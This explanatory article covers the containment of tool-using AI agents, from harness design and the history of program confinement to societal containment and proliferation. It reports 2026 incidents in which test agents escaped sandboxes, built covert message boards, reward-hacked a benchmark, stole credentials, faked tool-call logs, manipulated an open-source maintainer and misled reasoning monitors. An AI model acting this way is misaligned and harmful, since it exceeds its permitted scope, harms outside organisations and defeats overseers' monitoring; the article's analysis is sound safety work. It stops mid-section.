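# Containing Tool-Using AI Agents and Controlling Their Spread

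## What agents, containment and proliferation are

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs become actions and it receives the result of each action before taking the next. For example, an agent with the right tool can delete a file, whereas a chatbot can only explain how. Containment, in its narrow sense, means limiting what an agent can reach and change, whatever it tries to do. Proliferation is the spread of AI models, dangerous capabilities, or running agents to more people and places. Containment and proliferation are related because an agent that can operate a computer might use it to leave the environment its operators chose or to start more agents.

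*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The request covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves.

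Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) treat agency as a matter of degree in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They draw no line between agents and other systems, but call a system more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a person.

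### From model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the software that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, adds to the model. The software first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a description of the machine, and a list of available tools with the inputs each one accepts. The model receives this prompt and outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. One tool is the shell, which runs typed commands. If the output is a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a final message.

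The model acts on the computer only through the software around it, which engineers call the harness. Anthropic describes its product Claude Code as a harness and Claude as the model inside it.

People disagree about what else a harness must include. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires four things: a loop, tools, some management of what enters the model's context window (the limited amount of text it can take in at once), and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it. A loop with tools and no controls is not a harness under this definition. That seems too strict for a discussion of containment, where the uncontrolled loop is the case that most needs a name. The looser sense covers any software that passes the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results.

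*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, including memory, tools, sandboxing and permissions. It excludes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The paper also collects evidence that the harness changes what a fixed model can do. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a programming test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not control for computing power.

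The harness also matters for control, because a rule can be either an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow, or code that the model's output cannot override. For example, a developer could tell the model in the prompt to leave the customer database alone, or could enforce the rule by removing the database password from the machine. Prompt rules are also weaker in long tasks. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness summarises the conversation when the context window fills up, and the summary may omit detailed instructions from early on.

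Agents of this kind are recent. Toner and colleagues date the current wave to 2023, when open-source projects such as AutoGPT wrapped language models in simple loops that mostly got stuck. Participants at their May 2024 workshop asked an agent to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Later agents still failed at many tasks, as the SWE-Bench Mobile scores show, but could take on far larger ones. Gertler and colleagues describe an OpenAI team that has since built a product of about a million lines of code, none of it written by hand.

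### A coding agent with three tools

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a shell on a rented computer, access to a package registry (a public site where programmers download other people's code) and an email account. A developer asks it to update the library that handles dates, get the tests passing, and email the team when it is done.

The harness sends the request to the model, which first outputs a shell command to run the tests. Four tests fail, and the harness returns the error messages. The model then outputs a command to install the new version of the library from the registry. The agent edits two files and runs the tests again, and they pass. It opens the inbox to find the team's address, sends a summary, and ends its turn with a short message to the developer.

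Each of the three tools opens a different route into or out of the machine, and the shell opens the broadest. Anthropic's guide states that Claude Code can run any command its user could. A list of forbidden tools is therefore a weak safeguard. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, inventoried one coding agent's tools and sorted what they could do into ten effects. Five of the ten were still reachable through the shell after every named tool for that effect was removed.

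Installing software from a package registry brings strangers' code onto the machine and requires egress, meaning outbound network traffic. Commercial products that restrict egress commonly make an exception for registries. By default, Anthropic's cloud coding sessions can use their network to reach only package registries and a list of other approved sites. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* describes a similar default list for its Copilot agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex installs the required packages first, then works offline unless the user changes the setting.

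An agent with an email tool can contact people, and it cannot take back a message once it is sent. By contrast, Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore the old version. Anyone who knows the inbox's address can also send text to the model. If the model treats part of a stranger's message as an instruction, that is prompt injection. An email tool may also not be covered by the protections that apply to the shell. Bolin notes that in Codex, the sandbox (an isolated environment that keeps a program away from other systems) applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that users connect from outside have to enforce their own limits.

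The example also shows two kinds of failure. The agent could delete the project's only copy of its test data because its permissions were too loose, even if the sandbox worked perfectly. A program the agent started could also escape the sandbox, in which case no rule about which actions need approval will stop it. Gertler and colleagues draw this distinction and object to product descriptions that report a single "security layer", because buyers cannot tell from them which failure to expect.

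### Confining a program

The narrow sense of containment is older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file that its owner can read. Less obviously, it could encode a few bits in the bill it issues, or alternate between heavy and light use of the machine so that another program reads the message from changes in the system's speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel.

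Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson judged it impractical. He proposed a weaker rule that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. The coding agent breaks this rule because its operator cannot confine the registry or the world's mail servers and has no strong reason to trust them. Lampson was concerned only with leaks, but an agent can do damage without leaking anything. He suggested little for programs that simply do not do what they should, beyond certifying them in advance.

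Writers on advanced AI took up the idea under the name "AI in a box". In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and concluded that even this narrow design raises considerable problems of control. One problem is that the AI could persuade people to release it. In an informal role-play by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the person playing the AI sometimes talked another person into releasing it.

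Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, turned the box into an engineering problem. They did not think containment could make AI safe in the long run. They wanted barriers that would let researchers test a system without the system tampering with the test, breaking into other computers or leaving copies of itself behind. Cutting the internet connection would not be enough for this, because it protects neither the monitoring nor the hardware. They sorted the options by cost:

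- Light containment is cheap and convenient: virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes.
- Medium containment adds modest costs, for example specialised hardware or an independent system that supervises the AI in real time.
- Heavy containment aims to hold a superintelligent system, for instance by cutting its output to a few yes-or-no answers.

They expected competition between developers to rule out the heavy kind. They also found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had a critical vulnerability discovered in the previous two years.

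Today's coding agents mostly run in what Babcock and colleagues would class as light containment. The AI box of 2012 had one narrow channel to the outside, and the debate was about whether even that was safe. A coding agent, by contrast, starts with a shell and a network connection because it is of little use without them.

### Containing a technology

The second sense of containment applies to a whole technology. Its best-known advocate is Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who wrote *The Coming Wave* (September 2023) with Michael Bhaskar. The book names four features that make new technologies hard to contain and proposes ten steps for containing them. *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, an Axios interview from the week of the book's launch, reports that he had visited the White House twice since May and was proposing that governments license powerful AI systems. His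 example of success was aviation, which strict licensing has made very safe. The word "containment" was already familiar in Washington from Cold War policy towards the Soviet Union.

*Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024) defines containment as a set of technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms "for maintaining societal control of AI". The essay distinguishes this from putting AI in a sealed box, although it allows that rogue AI malware would need one. Its premise is that important technologies always spread, as the printing press did in Europe, from one press in the 1440s to around 1,000 fifty years later. Suleyman considers nuclear weapons at best a partial exception, given the thousands of warheads still deployed and the record of near-accidents. However, a technology counts as foundational largely because it spread, so examples of foundational technologies spreading are weaker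 evidence than they seem that important technologies always spread.

Containment can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. A company could confine its coding agent perfectly while a rival gives away an equally capable model that people can run without a sandbox. A country could also license every AI developer and still have an agent email a client list to the wrong address. The wider project is best called societal containment, to distinguish it from confining individual agents.

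### Weights, capabilities and running copies

Societal containment is largely about spread, and "the spread of AI" can mean several things. The first is the spread of weights, which are files that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. The permissions, logs and sandbox are part of the harness, so they do not come with a copy of the weights. The useful measures are therefore those taken before the weights spread, such as securing them against theft and considering carefully whether to publish them at all. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, it cannot recall the copies.

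Capabilities can spread without anyone transferring a file. A second developer may train a model with the same skills, or somebody may write a better harness for a model that is already public. Gertler and colleagues report that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, rose from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with an optimised one. A model that looked harmless at release may no longer look harmless two years later, even with the same weights. Guarding one company's servers does not prevent this kind of spread. The proposals that might help are limits on chips and training and, where those fail, resilience, which means reducing the harm a capability can do once many people have it.

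Much copying of agents is routine. Claude Code can start subagents to handle parts of a task, and a user can fork a session so that two continue from the same history. In self-replication, an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without a person doing it. If the agent copies only its harness, the model still runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can cut off the copy by closing its account. If the agent also copies the weights, the new copy can run without an account, so the developer can't stop it this way.

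Takashita offers a simple model of how the number of agents grows, in which each agent tries to start *b* others and the harness approves a share *p* of the attempts. Each agent then leaves *b* × *p* successors on average, so the population grows when *p* is above a threshold of 1/*b*. With four attempts per agent, the threshold is 25%. At an approval rate of 20%, each generation averages 0.8 times the size of the last and the line dies out. At 50%, each generation is twice the size of the last, and ten generations turn one agent into about a thousand. While the approval rate stays above the threshold, only a fixed limit on the total number of agents stops the growth. The model assumes an idealised harness, and nobody has observed a population of agents behaving this way. It suggests why running copies call for limits on their number, ways to identify them, and a working means of shutting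 them down, though these measures would not help with a stolen file.

### Open questions

NIST's first question to industry in January 2026 was which security risks of agents are distinct from those of traditional software. Containment raises the wider question of whether agents are harder to control than earlier technologies or mostly repeat old problems faster. Recent escapes from test environments are relevant, but how each one happened matters, because a careless network setting and a model that breaks out of a sound sandbox need different fixes.

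How much can an operator isolate a coding agent before it stops being useful? Which actions should need a person's approval, and will that person still be reading the requests by the fiftieth one? If the agent does harm, can anyone identify it and whoever was responsible for it? Can its developer shut it down, including any copy running on a machine the developer does not own?

The remaining questions are about societal containment. Someone has to decide who may hold the weights of the most capable models, and whether controls on chips delay the spread of capabilities long enough to justify their drawbacks. It is unclear what the law should require of developers before and after an accident, and whether rival states could agree to limits and verify that the others keep to them. If capabilities spread regardless, preparing for them might do more good than trying to hold them back.

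## The 2026 incidents in which agents left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents taking cybersecurity tests had acted against real companies or people. In such a test, an agent typically has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that would block hacking, because they want to measure how good the model is at it, so they rely on the sandbox to protect everyone else. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the models' capability was what had changed.

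OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to reach the internet, and theirs is the only case that the word "escape" fits well. Anthropic's and Meta's agents used a connection that a testing company had left open by mistake, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its test agents in sandboxes that were meant to have no direct route to the internet. The agents installed software through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted internally so that they would not have to contact public registries. Many of the agents shared one login to it. Access to Artifactory was a version of the exception for package registries that commercial coding agents also have, and it became the main way out of the sandboxes.

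OpenAI's technical report says agents first wrote a file to the package service on April 20, but clearer signs came in May. On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not open. It tried to get online through the service and failed. On May 12, another agent left a note on the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, and the service gradually turned into a message board.

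By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in the service. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet access, but the activity continued.

On June 26 agents gained administrator rights over the package service. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a working attack on a piece of software. A security tool raised an alert on June 27. The responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic knocked the service offline late on July 4.

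OpenAI only then found the administrator-level break-in. On July 5 and 6 it took the service down, rebuilt it without the shared login, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating, although the staff who responded on June 27 had identified the message board.

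The repair kept agents off the internet for less than a day after the restart. Early on July 8 they reached it again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Some of them worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed in a public dataset, and posted them to the board.

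The intrusion ran from July 11 to July 13. On the first morning, an agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal some of their credentials, and that afternoon agents began running commands on them. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 production workers (the servers that process datasets), copied four private code repositories, and took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also proposed a change to a private code repository, but nobody merged it.

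Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had accessed OpenAI's data.

OpenAI detected its own agents on July 19 because they had also been attacking its internal systems, and unusual activity under the package service's access rights set off an alert. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, by which time the agents had read 956 stored secrets. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones. OpenAI made the connection public on July 21, 13 days after the agents got back online and eight weeks after they first got online through the package service.

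OpenAI has since removed the package service from its research environment, put research agents in virtual machines and shut down the models concerned. It has also extended its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but that estimate comes from a retrospective test by people who knew what to look for. Alerts alone were also not enough, since staff received one on June 27 and let the run continue. The more relevant change may be a new rule that staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

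### The message board and the unsolvable tasks

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, and they spent six days at the company. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its cybersecurity filters turned off.

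Most of the trouble started with tasks that may have had no solution. Each ExploitGym task names a flaw in a program and asks the agent to build an attack that uses it, but some of these flaws cannot be used in an attack. The benchmark's designers did not intend this and estimate that it affects 30–40% of the target programs. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

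The impossibility of the task probably explains only part of that gap. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and an agent with an unsolvable task and a large budget works for a long time.

Agents that could not solve their task looked for another way to score, which is known as reward hacking. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, reports that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat, which METR describes as a way to compute the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so this cheat would have been enough. However, the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a second check would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended flaw. There was no such check, but they spent the following days trying to defeat it, and METR concluded that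 they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. METR's explanation seems more likely to be right about the later stages, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution.

The agents also cooperated without being asked. One acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments to get information for the group, even though they risked failing their own tasks. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and gave helping their peers as a reason to take part.

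Training had encouraged some of this behavior. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and found afterwards that the research model had learned to improvise channels for collaborating when the tool was off. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during at least one training run.

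At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR reviewed contain faked tool calls, in which the log shows one command but the agent ran another. All the cases METR found were small tests. Still, investigators depend on such logs to find out what happened, and METR could not rule out subtler fakes.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the agents' training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the adequacy of the response. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The counts of agents and messages come fairly directly from stored records, so they are probably more reliable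 than the findings about motive.

Observers disagreed about what kind of event this was. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos saw it as a familiar type of containment failure, while Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, the model broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic grouped these six runs into three incidents. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open,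 and neither company had noticed.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the practice target, found the real company instead and broke into it. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

The second incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it thought it needed a phone number to get an email address. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found a free email provider. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained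 that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the system as unrelated to the exercise.

These incidents went unnoticed for up to three months. The earliest took place in April, and Anthropic began its review on July 23. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, had identified the three incidents by July 24, and notified the organisations on July 27. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

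The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of runs with internet access that it had overlooked, while collecting transcripts to give to METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring about the number of such cases, although it depends on Claude's judgement of other Claude models.

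### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic changed its explanation of these incidents over six weeks. On July 30 it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from August 31, named an operational failure together with two problems in the models. By September 9, in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), those two problems had become the main subject:

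- Biased reasoning, meaning that a model reads the evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing.
- Recklessness, meaning that it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The July account relied on what the models wrote about their situation. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and reported several more tests.

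In the most telling of these tests, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the original transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed the internet wasn't real, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. In another test, fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw individual tool results without the preceding context and were much more likely to judge that they came from a real system. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found what it regards as only weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state.

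The results differed for the other two models. In July, Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for "cautious optimism". In most of Anthropic's reruns, however, that model continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that clearer instructions would have helped in that case.

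The new explanation adds to the old one. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

To find out whether later models behave better, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, a misconfigured exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. For two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the rate was roughly 30%.

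The improvement is large, but the 30% figure is hard to interpret. In every case the later models acted only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in this test. They may have correctly recognised a harmless exercise or been rationalising, as Mythos 5 had. Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the biased reasoning in its training, and its pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the problem was.

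Biased reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested new software that reads models' chains of thought after the fact, and it missed the PyPI incident because it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

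### The UK institute's test

Mythos 5 was also involved in the incident that AISI disclosed on August 4. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. It ran one challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

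In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it said harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

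AISI found the problem much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic had. The behaviour began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general network monitoring, and AISI was not monitoring the tests themselves as they ran.

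Difficult tasks contributed here too. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so removing impossible tasks would not fully fix the problem. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. AISI is now adding finer network controls, monitoring during tests, and checks that each task has a solution.

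### Meta, Moonshot and Google

Less is known about the remaining cases. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) on August 6 that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability after Irregular mistakenly left internet access open. According to a Reuters story in the Shepparton News, the technology news site The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered an unnamed company's internal systems. Irregular told Reuters, in a version of the story carried by The News, that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The Anthropic and Meta incidents therefore share a cause, so they are not independent evidence of how often testers make this mistake.

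The US company Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when the model escaped a sandbox that AISI had developed. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the model reached the internet and found the benchmark's answers on GitHub. Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI blamed the way Frontier Security had configured the sandbox. Both could be right, since a configuration error can open a route that a model with better guardrails would not take. Unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic models, Kimi K3 did not hack a third party, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*.

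The Google case did not involve a test environment. The AI Incident Database lists an allegation that a coding agent using Gemini 3.5 deleted about 30,000 lines of code in May 2026, disrupted a live website and produced a false report of the recovery. Google had not verified the allegation. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes another incident in ordinary work, in which an internal agent posted advice on a company forum without permission. An employee followed the advice, which exposed sensitive data to unauthorised staff for nearly two hours.

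METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table covers only cases in which agents being tested reached the internet.

| Incident | How the agent got out | Safeguards off? | Who noticed | How long it took | Harm |
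|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Unknown flaws in an internal package service | Yes | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI's monitoring later caught its agents | 11 days from July 8; 54 days from the first access through the service on May 26 | Code run on 41 production workers, four private repositories copied, credentials stolen |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model, from April | Connection left open by mistake | Yes | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | Up to three months | Three organisations breached; malicious package ran on 15 systems |
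| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6, January | Connection left open by mistake | Yes | Anthropic, preparing files for METR | About seven months | Third-party systems breached |
| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Internet access allowed on purpose | Yes | AISI's network monitoring | About three days, then an hour to contain | None found; a maintainer refused malicious code |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1, disclosed in August | Connection left open by mistake | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | One company breached and its systems reportedly altered |
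| Moonshot: Kimi K3, disclosed in August | Sandbox configuration, though the tester blames the model | Unclear | Frontier Security, the tester | Unclear | No third party hacked; benchmark answers copied |

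## Whether agents are harder to control than earlier technologies

The Coming Wave's online *Glossary* lists the four features that Mustafa Suleyman thinks make AI and synthetic biology harder to contain than earlier inventions:

- Asymmetry: small groups can do harm that once took a state, and defence costs more than attack.
- Hyper-evolution: the technology improves faster than institutions can respond.
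- Omni-use: one system serves a huge range of purposes, good and bad.
- Autonomy: the system can act without a person directing each step.

According to a 2025 review from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, falling costs drive all four. A review from Air University, which trains US Air Force officers, concludes that the book overstates the threat.

Suleyman's list covers whole technologies, but agents have two further properties that matter for control. Developers cannot fully specify or test what an agent will do, and an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way round it.

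### Cheap copying

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technology that governments have kept scarce. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to produce and which inspectors can detect and count. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, concludes that a similar international regime might suit some AI, provided it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor.

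Training a frontier model fits this description fairly well, because it takes a great many specialised chips in large data centres. The finished model is a file, which can be copied, unlike a kilogram of plutonium. Copying leaves the original in place, so the theft does not show up as missing stock. The supply of chips still limits the thief to some extent, because running the model requires them, and running a thousand agents requires far more than running one.

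Encryption software, another of Vermeer's precedents, is more similar to a file of model weights. The US government restricted strong encryption because it feared that adversaries would use it, then relaxed the controls under economic pressure and as knowledge of the methods spread worldwide. Export rules did little to stop the spread of software that people could copy or write themselves, and they would do little to stop the spread of published weights.

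However, a competent programmer can write a strong cipher from a published description, while reproducing a frontier model also takes data, chips and a good deal of unpublished know-how. Guarding weights should therefore delay their spread for longer than guarding ciphers did. A failure might also do more harm. Strong encryption mostly protects the people who use it, and its spread has proved manageable. The same may not be true of an agent that is good at breaking into computers. Vermeer advises caution about applying the encryption model to AI, and suggests genetic engineering as a better guide for AI that is easy to obtain but may pose great risks.

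### General use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against treating AI as an exceptional technology, but they largely agree with Suleyman on omni-use. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get into a company. The attacker might ask a model to collect public information about an employee and then write a persuasive message. Each request is innocent by itself, and the model cannot tell phishing from marketing. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

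The comparison also suggests that omni-use is an old problem, since computers and electricity had it too. But putting an agent to a new use takes less work, because it may need only a sentence where an ordinary computer needs a program. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder, where each rung reduces the effort needed to get a machine to do a new task.

Operators can also make an agent less general. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) wrote *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in response to NIST's request for information. They point out that two agents built on the same model can carry radically different risks, depending on what each may do, what it reads and how isolated it is. An agent that can only read one database is not omni-use in practice, but it is also much less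 useful to its owner than one with a shell.

Asymmetry between attackers and defenders is harder to assess because both can use the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often favours defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. The attack on Hugging Face shows that this advantage depends on access, and the asymmetry in that case was partly a result of policy. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company could not defend itself with OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models because the US government had made the developers limit what those models would do in cybersecurity, so it used Chinese open-weight models instead.

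### Speed

On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. According to the US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code the firm had stopped using in 2003. That old code had once counted completed trades so that it would stop when an order was filled, but engineers moved the counting function in 2005 and did not retest the remaining code.

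When the market opened, new orders set off the old code, and the eighth server kept sending trades for orders it had already filled. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned. Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to fail in the same way.

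Much of this is also true of agents. At OpenAI, too, people received an early warning and let the activity continue. The SEC's observation that speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event" applies to any automated system.

But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were slow compared with Knight's router. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds up the company's daily totals to 17,613 actions over about four and a half days, or fewer than three a minute. Speed was probably not what made them hard to stop. Knight's router did one thing millions of times, so an automatic cap on its total position would have caught it. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. An agent that reads a password file and logs in somewhere new may not exceed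 any such limit.

Both sides of the argument cite the US "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading programs helped cut the value of shares by nearly $1 trillion in about 15 minutes. Hayum and colleagues expect networks of agents to be less predictable than those programs and to have more authority. Narayanan and Kapoor see the crash as a case of successful adaptation, because regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. But circuit breakers rely on a measurable sign of trouble, such as a falling price, whereas detecting trouble with agents would often require judging a series of actions as a whole.

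### Behaviour that nobody can fully specify

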